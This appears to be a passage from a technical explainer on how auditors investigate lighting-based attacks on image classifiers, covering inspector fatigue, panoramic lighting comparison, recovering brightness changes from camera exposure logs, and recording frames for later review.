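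Giving inspectors more time reduces missed defects, but too much time leads to false alarms. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours of continuous inspection. Choosing good inspectors is also difficult. In studies of more than 1,000 airport security officers, no test of eyesight, reasoning or visual search explained more than 4% of the differences in how accurately they searched bags.

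People are worst at the searching part of inspection, and a deviation map removes most of that work. The auditor then only has to decide whether a coloured patch is wear, a printing fault or something else. But people who mostly watch a machine do the work tend to lose concentration, so an organisation might include objects with known alterations to check that the auditor still reports them.

### Light that is no longer there

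An altered object still has its altered shape when an auditor inspects it, but a lamp used to change the lighting may have been switched off or removed by then. The auditor's instruments measure only the light present during the inspection.

A light meter measures the strength of the light at one place, with its sensor facing one way. It can show that a room is brighter than recorded, but a single reading cannot distinguish a stronger lamp from one that has moved. Ordinary meters are also designed to match the sensitivity of the human eye, so they largely do not detect infrared light, which some cameras do.

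A panoramic capture records much more. The auditor puts a 360-degree camera where the object stood and takes several exposures to record both lamps and dark corners. A program can convert the panorama into spherical harmonic coefficients and compare them with those of an earlier panorama from the same spot, using the weighted difference $D$ described earlier. Daylight makes this difficult because the sun moves about 15 degrees an hour, or half a degree in two minutes. A half-degree shift was enough for a strong lamp to reach the limit of 0.1 on a coefficient. Two panoramas are comparable only if they come from the same time of day and similar weather.

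If the attacker's light has gone, the best evidence is whatever the camera recorded at the time. Most cameras adjust their exposure automatically, so a picture may look normal even though the light changed a great deal. The log can reveal the change. At a fixed aperture, the light from a surface is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{t\,g}$$

where $p$ is the surface's pixel value before any brightness correction, $t$ the exposure time and $g$ the gain, which is the camera's electronic amplification. If a wall keeps a pixel value of 100 while the exposure time falls from 10 to 8 milliseconds at the same gain, the wall has become 25% brighter. Doing the same calculation for red, green and blue shows whether the colour of the light changed, provided that the log also contains the white-balance settings. Shadows in the saved pictures show the direction of the light.

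The auditor can then try to reproduce the mistake. Using a scan of the object and a panorama of the room, they can render the scene with a lamp added at different positions and see which positions make the classifier give the recorded wrong label. A match shows that such a lamp could have caused the error, but a reflection from a passing van might have done the same. Records of the building's lights and the sun's position at that time can rule out some innocent explanations.

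Many systems save only the classifier's answer, which gives an auditor almost no evidence to examine. Saving the picture and camera settings for every decision takes more storage, so a compromise is to save them only when the label of a stationary object changes or the exposure jumps. A camera that saves one picture a second can miss a projector flash that lasts a tenth of a second, so the system should save the exact frame that the classifier used.
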